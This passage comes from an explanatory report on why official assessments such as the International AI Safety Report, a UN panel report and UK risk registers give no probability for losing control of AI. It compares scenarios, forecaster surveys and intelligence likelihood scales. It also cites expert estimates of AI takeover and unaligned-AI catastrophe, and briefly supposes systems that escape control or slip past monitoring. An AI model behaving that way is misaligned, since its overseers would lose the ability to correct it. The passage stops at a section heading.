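Governments may also be part of the reason the report gives no probability. Their nominees comment on every edition, and a text that describes several views is easier for all of them to accept than one that favours a particular number. However, the nominees have no veto, and under the 2024 rules Bengio could have included a probability and let anyone who objected print a dissenting note.

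The ban on policy recommendations may have had a similar effect. A probability is not a recommendation, but readers could easily treat a figure such as 10% as a demand for regulation. The report did not always avoid wording that could be read this way. In its conclusion, the interim edition invoked the precautionary principle and called it urgent to build consensus and to "put resources into understanding and addressing these risks".

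### The chair, the advisers and their own views

Bengio controls the report's wording, but the report is not a statement of his beliefs. The first two editions carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the views of the chair, the other contributors or the governments involved, and the third has a slightly softer version. The passages on loss of control summarise a field in which he is one participant.

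He takes a clearer position in his own research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also from 2025, is a paper of which he is the lead author. It states in its title a conclusion that the safety report leaves to the reader, and it proposes a different way of building AI in response. But like the report he chairs, the paper leaves open how likely loss of control is, so the two are closer on this point than the paper's tone suggests.

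Some of the report's advisers have given probabilities themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to both full editions, estimates 10% to 20%. Paul Christiano, who advised on the interim edition, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. The sections on loss of control mention neither figure. Hinton has described such numbers as gut feeling, which might be a good reason to leave his out of a summary of research.

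### Numbers in the other chapters

The International AI Safety Report often uses numbers. The 2026 edition gives many statistics on jobs, chatbot users and training costs, and it includes forecasters' probabilities for the pace of AI progress alongside scenarios from the OECD. Its chapters on biological weapons and risk management show more precisely where it stops giving numbers.

In the chapter on biological and chemical risks, Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. They cite a study finding that 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about 14% of the best-performing tools. Another study found that only 3% of 375 AI tools for biology had any safeguards.

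None of these figures is the probability of an attack. To estimate that, an analyst would also need to know how many people want to build a biological weapon, how many of them could get the materials and equipment, and how much a good AI adviser would improve their chances. Bengio and colleagues say the main gap in the evidence is in getting from capabilities to "risk estimates". Laws and treaties restrict the most direct experiments, so researchers often test whether AI helps people with similar but harmless tasks. Much of the relevant information is classified. It is unclear whether the existing tests overestimate or underestimate the risk.

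In 2025, several AI companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Companies can make this decision under the evidence dilemma without estimating a probability. They set a threshold for dangerous capabilities and add the safeguards if their tests cannot show that a model is below it. This method is cautious about capabilities, but it does not measure the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place.

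In the biological chapter, experts disagree about identifiable obstacles. Some argue that obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures would still be too difficult for most novices. Experiments can at least partly settle this dispute. In the chapter on loss of control, by contrast, experts do not even agree on which combination of capabilities would be sufficient for it to occur.

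The chapter on risk management covers several methods that produce or use probabilities. One is probabilistic risk assessment, which analyses complex systems under uncertainty and has been adapted by researchers for advanced AI. Another is the risk matrix, which ranks dangers by likelihood and impact. Some AI developers include a basic risk matrix in their safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend any of these methods, and caution that not all will suit every developer.

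The International AI Safety Report contrasts AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability. Computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Some companies have begun to define how much risk they will accept, but there is no established way to check those decisions before a model is released. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords, calls the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

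### The case for leaving the number out

To give a single probability, the report would have had to combine views that may have little in common. If five experts put the chance of losing control of AI at 0.1% and five others put it at 30%, the average is about 15%, which none of the ten believes. In a report backed by some 30 governments, that average would look like a scientific finding. Readers would learn more from a description of the two camps and why they disagreed.

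A probability would also have gone out of date quickly. The writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared in January, OpenAI announced early results for o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio said he had thought out of reach until recently. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the assessments were written. Such a note works reasonably well in a long report, but a newspaper that quotes a percentage two years later is unlikely to include it.

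Governments might also make the estimate wrong by responding to it. If they took a figure of 20% seriously and reduced the danger, the figure would soon be too high, even if it had been right at first. Weather forecasters do not have this problem, because their forecasts do not affect the rain.

The report's influence also depends on people with very different opinions accepting it as a fair summary. Someone who considers loss of control implausible can find that view in the 2026 chapter, along with the arguments that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. If the report put the risk at 10%, the same reader might dismiss all of it, including the less controversial chapters on fraud and cyberattacks.

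These are good arguments against an official consensus figure, but they are less convincing against describing the disagreement in more detail, which would not require anyone to average or endorse any estimates.

### What "experts disagree" leaves out

The 2026 summary attributes one view of loss of control to "some experts" and another to "others". This wording would be equally accurate if 95 out of 100 experts considered loss of control implausible and five considered it likely enough to merit attention, or if the numbers were reversed. A government would have good reason to respond differently in these two cases, but could not tell from the report which one applied.

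Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that catastrophic outcomes are implausible. Those counts depend on who publishes and on what the writers chose to cite, so they can't replace a survey.

The wording also makes it hard to tell how far apart the two groups are. An expert who calls something implausible might mean a chance of 2% or one in a million. The other group's position is even harder to interpret because it combines likelihood with severity. Two experts might both put the chance of an irreversible loss of control at 1%. One calls that implausible, while the other thinks a 1% chance of something so severe clearly merits attention. They would appear on opposite sides of the report's main disagreement, although they agree on the probability and differ only on how much a small chance should matter.

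The interim edition's section on jobs is more informative than the section on loss of control, though both were written under the same rules. It says economists currently consider scenarios of a dramatic fall in demand for human labour "relatively fringe", which is vague and contains no percentage but tells readers roughly how much support the view has. The section on loss of control says that "a subset of researchers" thinks the risk deserves consideration, which could mean a handful of people or nearly everyone.

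The interim edition contains the best reply to this objection, which is that opinion cannot replace research. A count of expert views would measure what experts believe, and the majority could be wrong. The count would also depend on whom the writers asked. Bengio selected the contributors to cover a range of views and backgrounds, so a poll of them would partly reflect his choices. A broader survey would face low response rates and the problem of deciding who counts as an expert.

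This is a sound reason not to treat a survey as a measurement of the risk. But the sentence "some experts consider such scenarios implausible" also reports opinion. Like the Government Office for Science's 2023 summary of its experts' views, it has the weaknesses of a survey without the details that would help readers judge it.

Even if the reasons behind experts' views matter more than the numbers, numbers could make those reasons more useful. The 2026 edition explains the disagreement through three factors, which help anyone who wants to understand the debate. Suppose two experts agree that a sufficiently capable AI system would have a 20% chance of developing a harmful tendency, and that there would then be a 50% chance of a deployment that gave it the opportunity to cause harm. They differ only on whether AI will become capable enough within ten years, which one puts at 5% and the other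 at 80%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.5% for the first expert and 8% for the second. They disagree only because they have different expectations about capabilities, so a government that knew this would pay close attention to the pace of AI progress. If they had differed on deployment instead, it might look first at which systems have access to power grids and banks.

The International AI Safety Report already describes a technique that could produce such a breakdown. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts answers a series of questionnaires, usually seeing a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Researchers have used it to explore possible futures with advanced AI. For loss of control, the questionnaires would have to specify a precise outcome, a deadline and an assumption about government policy. The report could then include the full spread of answers as attributed estimates,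 as it did in 2026 for the pace of AI progress.

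## Scenarios and outside forecasts in place of an official probability

The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives no probability of losing control of AI, but it gives governments more help planning for the pace of AI progress. Bengio and colleagues explain in the foreword that they added OECD scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. Only the forecasts include probabilities, and these come from people outside government.

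### Five British scenarios for 2030

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), by the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which also wrote Annex A, describes five versions of the year 2030. Over 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed to the scenarios.

The staff began with 27 uncertainties about the future of AI, such as whether systems will improve themselves and how much global conflict there will be. They grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": capability, ownership and access, safety, how widely people use AI, and geopolitics. They described two extreme outcomes for each. Capability, for example, might improve only gradually, or it might reach an early form of AGI that acts without human input and sets its own goals.

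Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The staff checked every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted to help choose the final five, and the staff wrote a story about how the world might arrive at each:

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** highly capable open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents.
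- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** technology firms control capable but narrow systems, and automation provokes a public backlash.
- **AI "Wild West":** many different actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and tools for malicious use multiply.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife Edge:** very general systems spread quickly through the economy, and one may be too capable for anyone to evaluate fully.
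- **AI Disappoints:** progress is slower than many people expected, and investors look elsewhere.

The staff considered likelihood only when ruling combinations out. They rejected 19, partly for being implausible, but wanted the final five to be "diverse and interesting". GO-Science calls a scenario plausible if the experts it consulted generally felt that it could happen. The inclusion of AI Disappoints among the five does not mean that it has a one in five chance.

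GO-Science also insists that scenarios are "never predictions", and the way it built them supports this. The five scenarios overlap, and the real future will probably contain elements of all of them, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. They leave out any new action by the UK government. GO-Science considers it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so it doesn't expect any of the five to happen exactly as written. It also left out largely favourable futures, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would take government action.

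These choices suit a set of test conditions. Officials can ask how a draft policy would perform in each scenario, or choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that might lead there. GO-Science does forecast a few background trends. It states that frontier models will become more capable over the next few years and that a few companies are likely to stay at or near the frontier.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) prepared the original scenarios quickly for the Bletchley summit and warned that parts might soon be out of date. It hopes the new set in its 2026 update will serve as a "shared baseline" for thinking across government. Departments could then plan for the same possible futures but still disagree about which to take most seriously. For example, the baseline would allow the Treasury to plan mainly for a disappointing decade and the Home Office for a dangerous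 one.

### The OECD's four paths

The scenarios in the 2026 International AI Safety Report are simpler. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four paths by the pace of AI progress and gives a historical comparison for each.

| Path | AI systems in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
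| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can carry out tasks on a computer but lack robust abilities to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

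Hobbs and colleagues state that this OECD working paper does not represent the official views of the organisation or its member countries. Bengio and colleagues, who worked with the OECD to include the scenarios in their report, call all four plausible and do not rank them. The four scenarios cover almost every course AI progress could take except going backwards, so calling them all plausible rules out very little.

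The OECD's paths would be easier to weight than the British scenarios because they lie along a single scale and hardly overlap. A forecaster could assign them probabilities that add up to 100%. Bengio and colleagues provide some evidence for setting those probabilities. They report that computing power, algorithms and data could technically keep growing exponentially until around 2030, and that shortages of chips or electricity will probably not prevent this, but they are less sure that companies will keep investing enough.

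In July 2026, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) stated that improvement in AI capabilities "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. This evidence makes the stalled path, in which AI hits fundamental limits soon after 2025, look less likely than it did in February. But the OECD and the International AI Safety Report published no probability for that path, so neither has an estimate to lower.

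### Planning without weights

Scenarios are most useful for finding measures that would help in all of them. GO-Science identifies three: reducing bias in AI models, improving people's AI skills and strengthening international cooperation. Ministers who disagree about how capable AI will become can still support these measures. Scenarios also show how uncertainties interact, which a probability can't do. For example, a highly capable model that anyone can download creates different problems from an equally capable one that a single company controls.

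Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers could underestimate quickly emerging capabilities or overreact to technical advances that may have little practical effect. They conclude that governments need contingency plans for several scenarios.

But governments cannot afford to prepare equally for everything, and scenarios without probabilities do not show which to prepare for first. Suppose a programme costs £100 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage if AI progress accelerates, but achieve nothing otherwise. On expected cost alone, it is worth paying for if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. A path described only as "plausible" could have a 5% chance or a 50% chance. Officials who approve or reject the programme must therefore rely on their own estimate of the probability, even if they never write it down, and nobody else can check it.

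GO-Science asks whether the benefits of open-source models justify letting anyone adapt a powerful system, and whether to slow development so that regulators can keep up. The answers depend heavily on how likely the dangerous scenarios are.

### Six years of progress in two

Outside forecasts can supply some of the missing probabilities. The International AI Safety Report takes its figures on a sudden acceleration of AI from a pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters took part. The organisers invited the experts for their technical research in AI or their experience forecasting its progress, and METR cautions that these experts do not represent AI experts in general.

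The central question was about "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

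The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both medians are fragile. With eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth highest answers, so one expert changing their mind could move it noticeably. Participants' written explanations also suggest that some understood the question differently.

Bengio and colleagues add that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" in scenarios where AI systems do better than human researchers on month-long research projects. Only the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, from 8%. The experts' estimate rose from 20% to 20.5%.

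Most of the disagreement between the groups disappeared when their forecasts were conditioned on AI systems outperforming people on month-long projects. A government unsure which group to believe could watch for such systems and expect the two forecasts to converge if they appear. Success on RE-Bench, a test of day-long research tasks, would be much less informative because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027.

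The study also covered outcomes closer to catastrophe, which Bengio and colleagues do not mention alongside the forecasts of acceleration. METR asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of Covid-19 and unprecedented changes in the world's energy consumption. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, so the experts' was at least 36 times higher. The gap remained when participants assumed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold.

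The experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI more than the figures of 20% and 8% alone suggest, because they could nearly agree about the technology and still disagree enormously about its effects. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI and expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were more sceptical, citing physical and technical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene. METR treats all these results as only "suggestive evidence".

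### The 2026 survey on catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

One question was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. A single plane crash caused by AI could meet this threshold, so the answers are weak evidence of how likely the worst outcomes are.

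A second question set a much higher bar, a catastrophe related to AI in which over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. With today's population, that means over 800 million deaths. Forecasters answered for two different worlds. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

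| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are not estimates of p(doom), because humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed a tenth of its population, and it could permanently lose control of its future without deaths on that scale.

The figures are also conditional, so anyone who wants an overall probability has to decide how likely each scenario is. If rapid progress has a 30% chance and slow progress a 70% chance, ignoring scenarios in between, the risk by 2100 would be roughly 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. This calculation assigns the scenarios probabilities, which they usually lack, and shows how much the result depends on them.

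The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes on this scale from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the risk to AI.

On another question, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released both models.

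No government or international body appears to have used the survey's catastrophe figures. The 2026 International AI Safety Report came out before the survey, and the UN panel's report, published three weeks after the survey closed, does not cite them. Bengio and colleagues do use earlier forecasts from the survey's panel on less alarming subjects, such as AI's performance in mathematics, the spread of self-driving vehicles and the share of US electricity that AI will consume. They evidently consider the survey's panel a respectable source, but they might still not cite its forecasts about the deaths of 800 million people.

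### How the choice of forecasters affects the number

Officials who cite an outside forecast can report a figure without defending it as the government's own view, and the forecast's question and date are published. Repeating a survey can also show whether opinion is changing. However, the figure depends heavily on whom the organisers invited.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

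Suppose each member of a 21-person panel gives a probability of either 20% (the concerned) or 0.12% (the sceptics). If eleven are concerned, the median is 20%. If one of those eleven is replaced by a sceptic, the median drops to 0.12%. Real panels have more varied opinions, so their medians would usually move less, but a government that quoted such a figure would still be relying on someone else's choice of panel members.

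Recent records on AI do not clearly show which forecasters are most accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found little difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that experts and superforecasters usually predict similar progress, and that experts tend to predict more when they differ. In one exception, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

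Experts as a group can also underestimate AI progress. Bengio and colleagues cite a forecast in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By 2026 the best score was already 88%, on a set that also includes research-level problems. This was a large miss, even though forecasts made at even odds should be too cautious about half the time. If experts have underestimated the pace of AI more generally, the rapid-progress row of the catastrophe table deserves more weight than they would have given it.

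Even specialists can have trouble with the wording of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the expert panel, because of an error involving the framing of one survey question. An official report that repeats a forecast in a single sentence can also repeat such an error, and its readers are less likely to see the correction.

### The UN panel's first report

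The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel, which is meant to document scientific agreement and disagreement without prescribing policy. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July and expects a comprehensive one in 2027.

The United Nations panel gives neither weighted scenarios nor an outside forecast for catastrophe. It warns that the gap between AI capabilities and methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without estimating how likely they are. It also states that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more autonomy, but does not say how large the risk is. The statement would be true of a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 5% to 20%. The panel adopts the term "evidence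 dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report but, unlike that report, does not describe rival expert views about how likely loss of control is.

The panel describes short-, medium- and long-term "trajectories" for AI that are successive stages of a single path, from early AI agents to networks of agents and finally to self-improving systems and "exponential acceleration of the technology". It attaches no dates or probabilities to these stages and includes no alternative in which progress stalls. This is closer to a forecast than to a set of scenarios, and a government that wanted to test its plans against different futures would find the OECD's four paths more useful.

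The panel is much more willing to use numbers for the economy. It reports that estimates of AI's economic effect differ by an order of magnitude, and it cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. Their median forecast for AI's contribution to US productivity was roughly 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to 1.9–2.0% if AI progresses rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute also offers outside forecasts conditional on a scenario for catastrophe. The panel may have used more numbers for the economy because economists have published many estimates that it could compare. It doesn't report a comparable range of forecasts for the chance of mass deaths.

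The panel's examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions include productivity, jobs and the use of AI by non-state actors to create pandemics. Loss of control is not among the examples, although the panel says elsewhere that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The panel also plans shorter briefs on urgent issues. The possible subjects it names include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, but not loss of control.

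## National risk registers and intelligence assessments that use number ranges

The UN panel gave no probability of an AI catastrophe, but governments estimate the likelihood of many other uncertain events, including pandemics, blackouts and attacks by hostile states. The UK government publishes percentage ranges for more than 80 of them, including some that have never happened.

Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, made a classic argument for estimating likelihoods in *Words of Estimative Probability*. Kent had worked on an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. The answer may have been unknowable at the time, because the Soviet leaders might not yet have decided. Kent argued that analysts still had a duty to judge how likely an attack was and to find words that conveyed their exact judgement. His argument also applies to AI, where officials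 often say they cannot give a likelihood because the outcome depends on decisions people have yet to make.

### How the UK government scores a threat

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the UK. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026.

For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government explains in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) that this is the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, it is an unknown pathogen that makes up to half of the population ill. Officials then place the scenario in one of five likelihood bands:

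- below 0.2%
- 0.2–1%
- 1–5%
- 5–25%
- above 25%

The percentages cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but the next two for malicious acts such as terrorism, because malicious threats can change much faster. Officials also score the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on the most severe consequences in seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and the environment. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local organisations review the results. The pandemic scenario has an impact score of 5 and a likelihood of 5–25%.

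This scale suits rare disasters better than the probability yardstick does. Each limit is five times the one below it, so three of the five bands lie below 5%, where the yardstick has only "remote chance". The bands also have no gaps between them. But the definition of a reasonable worst case could exclude an existential catastrophe as too extreme, and if officials did include one, its impact score could be no higher than that of a severe pandemic.

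The method has also failed in the past. The register in force before Covid-19 expected emerging infectious diseases to cause "up to 100 fatalities", as the researchers Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon pointed out in criticisms that Ord submitted to the House of Lords in *Three lines of defence*. They argued that officials concentrated too much on recent events and neglected risks whose likelihood was hard to estimate. If they were right, a register that covers only risks that officials can easily score will leave out some of the worst dangers.

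### Where AI stands in the register

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and does not score it as a risk of its own. Chronic risks gradually erode the economy, security or way of life over many years, while acute risks, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, need an emergency response. The government covers chronic risks in a separate document from acute ones.

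That document is the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced in 2025. It covers 26 risks and gives no likelihoods, because the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes traditional probabilistic assessment less effective. Its entry on AI describes biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses and a possible arms race between countries, and mentions that AI could help someone design a biological weapon. The entry does not mention loss of control, although its stated focus is frontier AI.

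The reason for leaving out likelihoods makes sense for many of the listed risks. Biased decisions and AI-assisted fraud already happen, so planners need to know how much harm they will do rather than whether they will occur. The reason makes less sense for a loss of control, which could happen suddenly. The government can also call a risk chronic and still score the emergencies it causes, as the register does for climate change by giving likelihoods for heatwaves and floods.

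Whenever officials update the UK's National Risk Register, those responsible for each acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse. For cyber attacks, the government explains that AI can automate an attack, speed it up and reduce the skill it requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a new scenario in the 2026 register, in which an attacker disables a water company's control systems and the disruption lasts several months. The likelihood of such an attack already includes any contribution from AI, so readers cannot tell how large that contribution is.

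In February 2026, the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister did not commit to including them (Jarvis, 2026). He replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included loss-of-control scenarios in its own AI risk register. He did not say whether officials had estimated how likely those scenarios were. When the new national register came out in July, the government's guide did not list loss of control among the additions.

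Answering a related question in March, a second minister wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that many experts took the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously (Narayan, 2026). This is a weaker claim than saying how likely that loss of control is.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled cyber attacks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on cyber threats, has been more willing to estimate probabilities. Its analysts use the yardstick for every judgement and have applied it to AI several times.

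The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published its first assessment of this kind, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in January 2024. It covered the next two years. The Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" (95–100%) increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, and that more advanced uses of AI were "unlikely" (25–35%) before 2025. It saw a "realistic possibility" (40–50%) that some highly capable states already had enough malware to train an AI model to write more of it.

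All of these judgements rested on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which the NCSC defines to include AI able to surpass people at most intellectual tasks. This assumption allowed the analysts to give fairly firm likelihoods, but it excluded from the analysis the possibility that worries people most about AI. The analysts advised readers to keep the assumption under review.

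In May 2025, the analysts looked ahead to 2027 in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. They no longer assumed that there would be no breakthrough, and warned instead that "Technical surprise is likely". On the yardstick, this would mean a 55–75% chance of being surprised. Their other judgements included these:

- Fully automated, advanced cyber attacks, with no skilled person involved at any stage, are "unlikely" to 2027.
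- There is a "remote chance" (0–5%) that everybody will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.
- If defences fall behind or do not change, there is a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 assessment contain the words "almost certainly". Most of them are about trends that had already begun, such as attackers using AI to work more efficiently. Analysts can more easily be confident about these than about a rare event, so the NCSC's record doesn't show that its analysts could estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The judgement about fully automated attacks is a better precedent, because the analysts gave a likelihood for a capability they did not think anyone had yet.

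One of these forecasts largely came true more than a year early. In 2025, the analysts considered it "highly likely" (80–90%) that AI would make skilled attackers better at finding unknown software flaws by 2027. By April 2026, according to The Record, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, was warning that frontier AI already enabled adversaries to find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale.

Probability terms sometimes change when a judgement is repeated. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes Horne in June 2026 as saying it was "highly likely" that attackers would use AI against known weaknesses in ageing technology in critical infrastructure by 2028. The think tank that hosted his lecture reported in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* that this would "likely" happen "at scale". On the yardstick, leaving out "highly"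 lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%. The think tank's summary also describes a larger outcome, so a reader comparing the two accounts cannot tell what the original judgement was.

### The US intelligence standard

American intelligence analysts also have to use set terms. In 2002 an official estimate wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and the National Intelligence University lists it among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, after that estimate and the 9/11 attacks, Congress required reviews of whether analysts properly expressed their uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) turned this requirement into a directive in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), is usually known as ICD 203.

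An analyst who expresses a likelihood must choose from one of two parallel lists of terms. *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) matches both lists to the same percentages. The second list has "improbable" for "unlikely", for example, and the first runs as follows:

| Probability | Term |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely |
| 20–45% | Unlikely |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance |
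| 55–80% | Likely |
| 80–95% | Very likely |
| 95–99% | Almost certain |

Like the yardstick, the American scale has seven steps and stops short of certainty. Unlike the yardstick, it has no gaps between its ranges. The same word can also cover different probabilities in the two countries. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for a chance of one in a thousand. The UK register handles such low probabilities better than either intelligence scale.

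ODNI's *ICD 203* also directs analysts to explain why they are uncertain, for example because they lack information or depend on an assumption, and, where appropriate, to identify indicators that would make them more or less uncertain. An analyst can therefore give a likelihood for a poorly understood threat and explain the weaknesses of that estimate. But the directive does not require a likelihood estimate for every threat, so it would not force an American agency to publish a figure for AI catastrophe.

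A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that analysts seldom use the scale because it is restrictive and cumbersome, and recalls that debates over whether to call an event "likely" or "very likely" made no difference to the reader. This complaint is fair when both terms would lead to the same decision, but the difference between 1% and 10% might matter much more for an event that could end civilisation.

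### Ord's figures and two Lords committees

Parliament received a much more specific estimate from Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His evidence to the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning broke down his overall figure of one in six for an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years:

| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | About 1 in 10 |
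| Engineered pandemics | About 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human causes | About 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

AI accounts for more than half of the total in Ord's figures. He described them as "rough personal estimates" and said other experts would differ. The House of Lords published them with the rest of his evidence, so they are on the parliamentary record under his name.

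If the risk from AI were spread evenly over the century, Ord's 10% chance in 100 years would be 1 − 0.9^(5/100), or about 0.5%, in any five years. This falls in the 0.2–1% band, where the government already places other risks. By the same method, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade gives just over 5% in five years, which is in the same band as a pandemic. If officials classed a rogue AI system as a malicious threat and used two years instead of five, Hubinger's figure would drop to about 2%, one band lower.

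These conversions are only illustrations, since both men probably expect the danger to grow as AI becomes more capable. They show that low probability does not keep AI catastrophe out of the register; disagreement is a more serious obstacle. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a 0.08% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress was slow, which belongs in the lowest band. Officials could choose almost any band except the highest, depending on whom they believed and which outcome they had in mind.

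A second Lords committee, the Communications and Digital Committee, did state likelihoods in its February 2024 report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It judged that a catastrophe causing thousands of UK deaths was not likely within three years but could not be ruled out. It also considered it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within the next decade.

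On the yardstick, "highly likely" means 80–90%, so the second of those judgements implies a 10–20% chance that existential risks will materialise within ten years, the same range that Geoffrey Hinton gives. The committee's generally calm view of the subject suggests that it had a much smaller chance in mind. Likelihood words work poorly for events that people expect not to happen, because the percentage that matters is the small remainder.

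### RAND's assessment for the US government

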